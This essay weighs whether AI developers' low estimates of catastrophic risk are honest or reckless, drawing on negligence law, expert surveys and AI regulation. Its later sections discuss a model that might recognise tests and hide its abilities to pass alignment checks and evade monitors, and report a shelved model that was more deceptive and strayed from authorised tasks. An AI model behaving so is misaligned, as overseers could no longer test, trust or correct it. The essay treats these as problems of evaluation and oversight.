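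The optimism of AI leaders as a group may come from who chooses to start AI companies rather than from bias. Suppose the evidence best supports a risk of 20%, and 100 equally careful people make honest estimates, some too high and some too low. Ten of them arrive at 5% or less, and only those ten start AI companies, because the others think it too dangerous. Every founder is then far too optimistic, though none has reasoned in a self-serving way. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that the people who most feared superintelligence did not found OpenAI, although they think the founders had to convince themselves.

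This reply stops protecting a founder once she realises that people with higher estimates of the risk stayed out of the industry, because she then has a reason to suspect that hers is too low, even if she can find no mistake in her reasoning. The reply also doesn't apply to everybody. Some people join AI companies because they are afraid of the technology and want to make it safer, and others leave when they become more worried.

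### What good faith would look like

Admitting that one might be biased is fairly weak evidence of good faith. When experimenters told players in the mock lawsuit about the bias, the warning had no effect on their guesses or on how often they settled. The players expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Similarly, a director who opens a speech by acknowledging her conflict of interest may be no less biased for knowing about it.

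Listing the weaknesses in one's own case worked much better. In the 1997 experiment, 98 business students played the same lawsuit, and about half of them had to make such a list first. The plaintiffs' average guess was $21,783 higher than the defendants' without the list, but only $4,676 higher with it. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Some students may just have given the answer they thought the instructions called for, and a smaller gap between two guesses does not prove that either was closer to the truth. But the result suggests that people can adjust their beliefs to account for evidence against them if something makes them look at it.

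The director could likewise write down, before deciding, the strongest reasons to think that the risk is 20% and what result would persuade her to stop. If she waits until the results arrive, she will choose a standard already knowing which one lets her continue. She could also ask people who have no part in the project for an estimate, and give them everything they need. The lawyer in the deep-fryer case had no stake in the answer either, but the company withheld the one fact he needed to know where to look. A later section considers how to give outside reviewers real independence.

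How a director treats people who bring bad news may be the best evidence of whether she wants to hear the truth, because it is hard to fake. When OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, it lost an experienced critic, and everyone who stayed could see what had happened to him. A director who promotes an engineer after he delays a launch has given something up to hear the truth. She should also keep the burden of proof the same as a deadline approaches, which Thiokol's managers failed to do.

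She might say that she is too busy to study every objection. Clifford imagines a man who gives this excuse and replies, "Then he should have no time to believe." That is too strict for most of life, in which people have to trust experts and get on with their work, but it is a fair answer to someone who has found the time to build the system. If her records show that she listed the objections, commissioned the outside estimate and set a point at which she would stop, a jury would have good reason to think her 5% estimate was an honest attempt to find the truth. It would have less reason if she had twice reached that point and moved it.

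## Relying on the optimistic side of an expert dispute

Suppose the director relied on what specialists had written about the risk instead of working it out herself. One respectable group put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and another put it at 20%. She adopted the 1% figure and built her system. When critics call her reckless, she answers that she followed expert opinion. Doctors who make this argument in court often win.

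### How far apart the experts are

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

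Expert panels give a better picture of the profession than its most quoted members do. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will have killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put this chance at 2% if AI improves slowly, and at 10% if AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

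However, a median does not show how much experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts on all subjects came from experts disagreeing with one another, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave higher figures for a much nearer date. They thought that if companies and governments carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but they counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that even "doom" means extinction to some people, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Some of the dispute is therefore about definitions, and a director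 who quotes a low figure for extinction has not answered a critic worried about a million deaths.

Experts were just as divided a few years ago. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports on a 2022 tournament in which the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 1%. In spring 2023, the project described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried forecasters to find out why they disagreed, but they finished still far apart. Later that year, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart surveyed AI researchers for the research group AI Impacts. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

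| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Human extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | A million deaths or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, with no new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |

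### What the record on AI progress can settle

One way to choose between experts is to check whose past predictions came true. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but what they promised within six months usually arrived within 18 months.

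The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve anything like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous unsolved or once-unsolved questions. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, which its AI agents had found and a computer had checked. Forecasts for software were closer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Todd had predicted six hours and thinks AI is on course to reach that.

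Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, but that doesn't show they are wrong to think it fairly safe. Predicting how capable a system will become is different from predicting whether people can control it. Company leaders have the best record of predicting the speed of progress, and they disagree with each other about the danger. Nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe, because someone who gave a 1% chance by 2100 and someone who gave 20% would both have expected no catastrophe by 2026. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, which gives some support to people who think society will have time to adapt.

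The record matters to anyone whose low estimate assumes slow progress. The median expert on the panel thought a catastrophe five times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one. If the director's 1% estimate comes from people who expected AI to remain a helpful assistant, and she is building something that outperforms every human expert, that estimate does not apply to her system.

### A responsible body of opinion

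English law has protected doctors who follow one side of a medical dispute since Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957). John Bolam received electric shock treatment for depression. His doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, nobody held him down, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors always used relaxants, while others thought the drugs had their own dangers. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

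In 1984 the House of Lords added that a judge may not find a doctor negligent simply because the judge prefers the other side's experts. Pennsylvania has a similar rule for doctors who choose between two schools of thought, but a considerable number of respected practitioners must support the doctor's choice.

If courts applied Bolam to the director in this form, she would only have to show that the 1% estimate comes from responsible experts. Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997) made the test more demanding. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, had trouble breathing in hospital. The doctor did not come, and Patrick suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. The hospital admitted that she should have come, but argued that she would not have put a tube into his airway, and that this would have been proper. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have used a tube, and three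 disagreed.

The House of Lords ruled for the hospital. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court can reject an expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. If the opinion weighs risks against benefits, the experts must have considered both and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject medical opinion only rarely. One case he relied on concerned Hong Kong solicitors, who customarily paid the money for a property in return for another solicitor's promise to send the documents. In that case, the solicitor who made the promise took the money and disappeared. The Privy Council found the lender's solicitors negligent because the danger was obvious and easy to avoid, even though almost everyone in the profession did the same.

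A court could examine the reasoning behind some optimistic arguments about AI. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the danger by listing the ways humanity could survive powerful AI. Technical progress might stall, governments might ban it, the systems might share human goals, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous ones. Leonard Dung objects that the list may be incomplete, because well-behaved AI systems might restrain the others. If so, the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt it matters much. A judge could not say which side is right, but could see that Dung has a reason for his lower figure.

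Other optimists may not have considered the danger closely enough to pass the test. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with them. This does not show that they are wrong, because people who find an idea implausible seldom study it, and those who do study it may already have been worried. But the *Bolitho* test is whether the experts turned their minds to the risk. A director who relies on a famous engineer's offhand remark that the whole subject is science fiction would have trouble showing that the engineer had done so.

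### When the people at risk have not consented

Unlike a doctor's patient, the public has not agreed to the director's risk. That alone does not make Bolam irrelevant, since courts apply it to other professions too. An engineer can cite accepted practice even when her bridge collapses on a passerby. But accepted practice in bridge building is based on experience with many bridges, and both groups of doctors in Bolam had treated real patients. Nobody has ever built a system like the director's, so the experts who say 1% are defending a forecast without a record of safe results to support it.

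A more important limit here is that Bolam does not decide which risks a doctor must disclose, as the UK Supreme Court held in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was small, so there was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not tell her, partly because the doctor thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small. The baby was born with severe disabilities. Medical opinion still governs how to treat a patient, but the patient decides whether to run a risk.

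By the same reasoning, the most AI experts could settle is how large the risk is. Even if they all agreed on 1%, it would not follow that the director may expose eight billion people to it. The profession would probably also answer that question differently from the public. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In an earlier survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked the public and people who use AI as the most vulnerable to its risks, and put developers and governments among those most responsible for reducing them.

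Bolam is a civil negligence rule, and expert support might help the director more in a criminal court. If prosecutors wanted to judge her by the evidence instead of her own belief, they would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the evidence supported an estimate above 1%. If respected specialists testified on each side, a jury might never be sure of that.

### A defensible view that nobody held

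Suppose the director privately thought the risk was about 15%, but knew of a respectable paper that put it at 1% and cited the paper whenever anyone asked. The US Supreme Court considered in two civil cases whether a person can rely on a reasonable opinion she did not share, though the opinions at issue were about the meaning of legal texts.

Safeco v Burr (2007) concerned a law that required insurers to notify customers whom they charged more because of a credit report. Safeco thought this covered only increases, so it sent no notice to new customers whose first quote was higher because of their credit. The Court thought Safeco had misread the law but had not been reckless, because the text was unclear and Safeco's reading was not objectively unreasonable. In a footnote, the Court rejected the argument that bad faith could make a company liable even though its reading was reasonable. Some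 lower courts concluded that a company could defend itself with an interpretation its lawyers had thought of afterwards.

SuperValu and Safeway, two chains with pharmacies, tried that defence. They had sold many drugs at a discount while reporting higher prices to government health programmes that asked for their "usual and customary" prices. An appeals court ruled for them because someone could reasonably have read the phrase to mean the full price. In United States ex rel. Schutte v SuperValu (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that what matters under the False Claims Act is what the companies believed when they made the claims, and that Safeco had concerned a different statute.

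The Court imagined a driver who passes a sign telling him to drive at a reasonable speed. The sign is vague, but a police officer has told him that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable, and the cars around him are doing 48. He cannot rely on the sign's vagueness if he already knows, or strongly suspects, what it means.

On the standard account of recklessness, SuperValu is the better guide, because a director who believed the risk was 15% took a 15% risk, whatever lower estimates she could have cited. Her best defence would be Stark's view that people should not be convicted for fearing a danger that nobody had good reason to fear, but the group that estimates the risk at 20% has presumably given her such a reason.

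### Choosing whom to believe

An honest director who lacks the expertise to settle the question still has to decide whom to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that a layperson choosing between rival experts should look at how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualifications they have, what interests might bias them and how good their past judgements were. Self-interest could also bias the director's choice of which expert to trust.

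Goldman warns against just counting the experts on each side. A hundred followers who repeat whatever their guru says add no weight to his opinion, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. More experts add weight only to the extent that they reached their views at least partly on their own.

AI models provide a new example of agreement that adds very little evidence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them the question that AI Impacts had put to researchers in 2023. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, whereas the researchers' had run from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks that the models probably reflect an average of what people had already written, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys or experts. Human experts can echo each other too. Cappelen and colleagues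 point out that their own estimates fit well with surveys of the industry, which is reassuring only if the surveys did not influence the estimates.

None of Goldman's tests clearly favours the director's side. The optimists and the pessimists both include distinguished scientists, have answered some of the other side's arguments, and have motives that could bias them. The record on AI progress does not show who is right about the danger. The director may reasonably lean towards the optimists, but she has no good grounds for ignoring the pessimists.

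### Why 1% and 20% do not add up to 1%

Philosophers disagree about how far people should change their minds when someone equally competent disagrees with them. David Christensen imagines friends working out each person's share of a dinner bill in their heads. One gets $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. On the conciliatory view, which Christensen defends, each should become much less confident. On a steadfast view, a person may keep her answer if she reasoned correctly from the evidence. Thomas Kelly once defended this view, arguing that another person's mistake does not change what the evidence supports.

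The steadfast view helps the director less than it seems to. It allows the friend who did the sum correctly to stand by her answer, but the director has no reasoning of her own to stand by, because she just looked at two answers and adopted the one she preferred.

If she thinks one of the two groups is right but is not certain which, her own probability of catastrophe is an average of 1% and 20%, weighted by her confidence in each group.

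| Her confidence in the 1% group | Her overall probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 2.9% |
| 95% | 1.95% |
| 99% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 1% |

If she is 90% confident that the optimists are right, her risk is nearly three times the 1% she quotes, and the expected deaths rise from 80 million to 232 million. She can use 1% only if she is certain that the pessimists are wrong. In Jones's model, faster growth alone justified a risk of up to 4.9% for people with moderate risk aversion and 1.9% for more cautious people. She would have to be about 80% sure of the optimists to stay within the first limit and about 95% sure to stay within the second.

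This also affects what a court should count as her belief. If she testifies that she accepted the 1% figure, a prosecutor can ask how sure she was that the other group was wrong. If she says "fairly sure" and means 80%, she believed she was taking a risk of nearly 5%. The prosecutor would not have to show that the optimists were unreasonable.

Some forecasters instead combine two estimates by multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, which gives a combined probability of 4.8%. This method can suit experts who each hold part of the evidence, but it gives great weight to anyone who is extremely confident. If the optimists said one in a million instead of 1%, the result would drop to 0.05%, while the ordinary average would still be 10%. The choice of average also matters in the 2023 survey, where Kauk reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of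 16.2%. A person who thinks each respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean. None of these methods justifies using only the lowest estimate.

A critic who simply adopts the pessimists' 20% risk estimate also relies on only one side of the dispute. Someone who is 80% sure the optimists are right should not campaign as if the risk were 20%, especially if delay would lead to deaths.

### When any one of several people can go ahead

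The director is probably not the only person deciding. If several companies could each build a system that endangers everybody, the one that goes ahead is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles.

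Suppose several careful, unbiased actors each estimate the value of the same project, and each goes ahead if her own estimate is above zero. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, and the project's true value is below zero by one standard deviation, the typical size of an error. A single actor goes ahead wrongly only if she overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors, all of them hold back 42% of the time (0.841⁵), so at least one goes ahead wrongly 58% of the time. With ten actors, this rises to 82%.

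The five could avoid most of these mistakes by voting, since a majority would wrongly approve the project only about 3% of the time. If they cannot vote, each could go ahead only if her estimate is at least 0.83 standard deviations above zero, which brings the chance that anyone goes ahead wrongly back down to 16%. If the project is good, with a true value one standard deviation above zero, at least one of the five still goes ahead more than 98% of the time. A lone actor who followed the same rule would be too cautious, taking up such a project only 57% of the time instead of 84%.

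The chance that at least one actor is wrong would be smaller if the actors made the same errors, as companies that read the same research might. If their estimates were identical, that chance would be the same for five actors as for one. Bostrom and his colleagues also note the reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can block a project, so the most pessimistic member decides and good projects fail.

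AI companies now face a decision of this kind about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether this could lead to an explosion in capability and how dangerous it would be. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. He uses game theory to analyse how one party should decide whether to start when another faces the same choice.

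If the director finds that four capable competitors have looked at the same project and declined it, she has evidence that her own estimate is too favourable, though the evidence is weaker if they declined because they lacked the money. If her competitors are going ahead, that should not reassure her much, since each may be doing so only because it expects the rest to. Her argument that a rival will build the system anyway may rest on the behaviour of the company whose estimate is most mistaken.

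### Reasons not to defer

There may be no experts on this question. Axios observes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating AI researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. When they asked researchers for their greatest worry, only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with the higher estimates, because a person could think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about its methods have led people to underestimate how robust it is. But if the critics are right and all these figures are poor, the director cannot rely on her 1%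 any more than on the 20%.

Deferring to the majority can also perpetuate its mistakes. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy". If everyone had adopted the average forecast, nobody would have been right. Science needs people who hold on to unpopular views and look for evidence to support them.

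That is a good argument for letting the director believe the optimists, publish her reasons and try to persuade others, but a weaker one for letting her act alone. Schmidt's prediction would have harmed hardly anyone if it had been wrong. A person can think her colleagues are mistaken and still accept their decision, as jurors and cabinet members often do.

Her best reason for not deferring is that she may know something outside experts do not, such as a method her engineers have found for controlling the system. In that case, the experts who say 20% are estimating the danger of a different system, and their disagreement is little evidence about hers. She can find out whether this explains the disagreement by showing them the evidence. If they study the method and lower their estimate to 2%, she has a much better answer to her critics than an optimistic paper. If they still say 20%, she can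 no longer attribute their disagreement to ignorance of her method.

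## How laws and outside reviewers test an AI developer's own judgement

The director is free to keep her evidence from outside experts. Real AI developers have less choice, because California, New York and the European Union now regulate how they manage catastrophic risk, and the largest companies have published safety frameworks. None of these rules makes reckless risk-taking a crime, and breaking one is not the same as being found criminally reckless. But they show how far lawmakers and companies will trust a developer's honest opinion of its own risk.

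### Honest and reasonable statements in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train "frontier" models, the ones that use the most computing power, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is a much lower threshold than the director's.

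Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. As Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains, a statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators added this exemption by amendment and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

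Suppose the director publishes her 5% estimate, and a court finds it materially misleading because the evidence she had supported 20%. The exemption requires a statement to be both reasonable and made in good faith, so her sincerity alone is not enough. If she privately believed the risk was 15% but cited the paper that put it at 1%, she did not speak in good faith, even if the paper made her statement reasonable. In requiring sincerity, California's rule is closer to SuperValu than to Safeco.

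However, the exemption covers what developers say, not the risks they take. A director who truthfully announces that she is going ahead despite a 5% chance of catastrophe has misled nobody. She would break SB 53 only if the framework her own company wrote and published required her to stop. A court applying the Act would not have to decide whether the benefits justified the 5% risk.

The Act gives the state some information before a release by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document can face a penalty under California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025). In published documents, developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger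 security. But under California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A court could therefore later learn what a developer knew at the time.

### The prohibition New York dropped

New York's legislature originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI, an advocacy group, described this rule in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and wanted a similar federal one so that the public would have some recourse against a company that failed to protect it.

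That version never took effect. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amended text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with one much closer to SB 53 and dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a delay that gives developers more time to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still states the legislature's intention that developers take "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That statement doesn't impose a duty, but a court might use it to interpret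 the duties that remain.

The original ban resembled the second half of the definition of recklessness. A court would have asked whether the risk was unreasonable, and the developer's own opinion would not have been decisive. The ban could have been enforced before anyone was hurt. The best argument for dropping it is that no court has ever ruled on when such a risk is unreasonable, so an honest developer could not have known in advance whether a release was legal. But removing the ban left the developer to decide how much risk to accept. The legislature could instead have reduced the uncertainty by having a regulator rule on each model before its release.

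### Europe's acceptance criteria

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of human control. One way to show compliance is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer must set and justify criteria for acceptable risk, usually as measurable levels of capability. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks. It may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria.

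To satisfy the code, the director would need a reasoned standard that allowed for her own error, and she would have to apply it during development as well as before release. Saying that she had thought hard about her 5% would not be enough. The code does not set an acceptable chance of catastrophe, so the company makes the first judgement. The Commission can then ask for evidence, evaluate the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

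### Who accepts the remaining risk inside a company

Under the companies' own frameworks, the final decision usually stays inside the company. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept any remaining risk, and a board committee can reverse their decision. In Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, an "appropriate corporate governance body" decides whether the case for releasing a model is adequate.

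Anthropic's policy has become less strict about stopping. In 2023 the company promised to plan its finances so that it could afford to pause. The March 2025 version dropped this promise but still committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, from 2026, abandoned the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, according to criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company instead publishes a risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that these reports should be candid even when a model poses a serious risk in absolute terms but adds little to the risk from competitors' models. That distinction allows the director to make her argument about her rival.

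Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses its models internally. If he is right, laws that hold developers to their own promises have a weakness, because a careful lawyer will advise a developer to promise as little as possible.

Dario Amodei replied to Calvin in October 2026, defending the changes to the policy and the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. He argued that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and putting strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models. These decisions are good evidence of sincerity. Flexibility is valuable in a field that changes every month, since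 a rule written in 2023 may guard against the wrong danger. But a company that can rewrite a limit once it reaches it is relying on its own judgement when the pressure to go ahead is greatest.

| Rule | Is an honest view of the facts enough? | Who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, a misleading statement must also have been reasonable | The developer |
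| RAISE Act as first passed | No, the risk itself had to be reasonable | A court |
| RAISE Act as amended | The legislature hopes for "due care" | The developer |
| EU code | No, the developer must justify its criteria and add a margin | The developer, subject to the Commission |
| Company frameworks | It depends on what the company promised | The company's leaders or board |

### Unreasonable confidence

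In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer argued that companies' safety frameworks make developers look more certain than is justified. They examined frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None specified how much risk the company would accept after all its precautions or described a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

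Collman and colleagues compare developing AI to crossing a minefield. People need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and allow for the ones they cannot detect. The frameworks mostly dealt with risks that developers could already detect. Anthropic, for example, recognised that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left it out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that poor understanding is a reason to estimate a larger and more uncertain risk, not to leave it out.

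They also accuse companies of confusing what a test found with what is true. They quote the frameworks and insert the missing qualifications, so that "models that pose risks of severe harm" becomes "models that we assess to pose risks of severe harm". A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing the test doesn't prove the model lacks it, because the model may be hiding the ability or the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

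Collman and colleagues expect critics to attack any figure that companies publish, and think this is largely why companies should publish one, because people can only correct an estimate they can see. A developer might object that a made-up number is worse than none. NASA's managers did have a disastrously wrong figure, but Feynman could challenge it only because they had given it, which supports Collman and colleagues' view.

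The companies have since replaced the versions that Collman and colleagues reviewed, so some of the criticism is out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the limitations of its argument about misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it also has a part on the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, which partly provides the weighing that Collman and colleagues asked for. But the report still grades risks in words such as "low" and "very low". A reader cannot tell whether "low" means 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000, and for a risk of human extinction that difference may decide whether going ahead is justified.

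### A right answer on weak grounds

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Its supporting claims include that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from lesser problems. The overall rating rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low".

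METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

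A company can be right that its model is probably safe even if it had almost as much reason to think so before testing it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model always passes a certain test, but a dangerous one also has an 80% chance of passing. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 5% to about 4%. If a dangerous model had only a 2% chance of passing, the same result would reduce the chance that the model is dangerous to about 0.1%.

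A second weakness can arise when an argument relies on several safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 20% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But a model that can recognise tests might use that one skill to hide its abilities, pass the alignment tests and avoid the monitors. The chance of all three failing could then be close to 20%. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

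The grounds for believing a model is safe matter most when the company builds the next one. If the July 2026 models were safe because their abilities were limited, that reason no longer applies once the company builds something more capable. A belief held on such grounds can be true but unreasonable. Even so, a developer that sincerely believes a risk is low, and is right, is not reckless on the standard account, however poor its reasons. The review could change the developer's position later, because a company that has read it cannot say, when it builds a stronger model, that nobody had thought its methods might miss a danger.

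METR's reviews of the risk from AI that speeds up AI research found a related problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic's August report rated the risk "low", but the company's best tests could no longer distinguish between models because all the models scored near the top. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to trigger precautions before the danger is great, but it is of little use if Anthropic cannot tell when its models have reached it.

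### A release that did not happen

OpenAI has shown that a company's own standards can stop a release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

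The decision presumably cost OpenAI sales and gave its competitors an opportunity, so it is better evidence of good faith than any speech about safety. The German robbers, by contrast, used the leather strap when their safer plan failed.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that the models it does release are safe. A failed alignment test is strong evidence of a problem, but a pass is weaker evidence that there is none. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and outsiders would need to know why it passed before they could say whether the company had fixed the deception or only made it harder to detect. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra also came too late to prevent any harm during testing or internal use, because OpenAI had already trained the model.

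### What reviewers need

Anthropic and OpenAI both set their own standards and judged whether they had met them. Outside reviewers can correct for some of the bias this can cause, but only if they can see the evidence and report what they find. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, when a company can suppress reviews, the published ones may not be representative.

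For its November work, METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, and could say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Someone who fears an AI race should take that reason seriously, since publishing the evidence might make the race worse. A government body that could read everything and publish only its verdict would avoid the problem, provided people trusted it.

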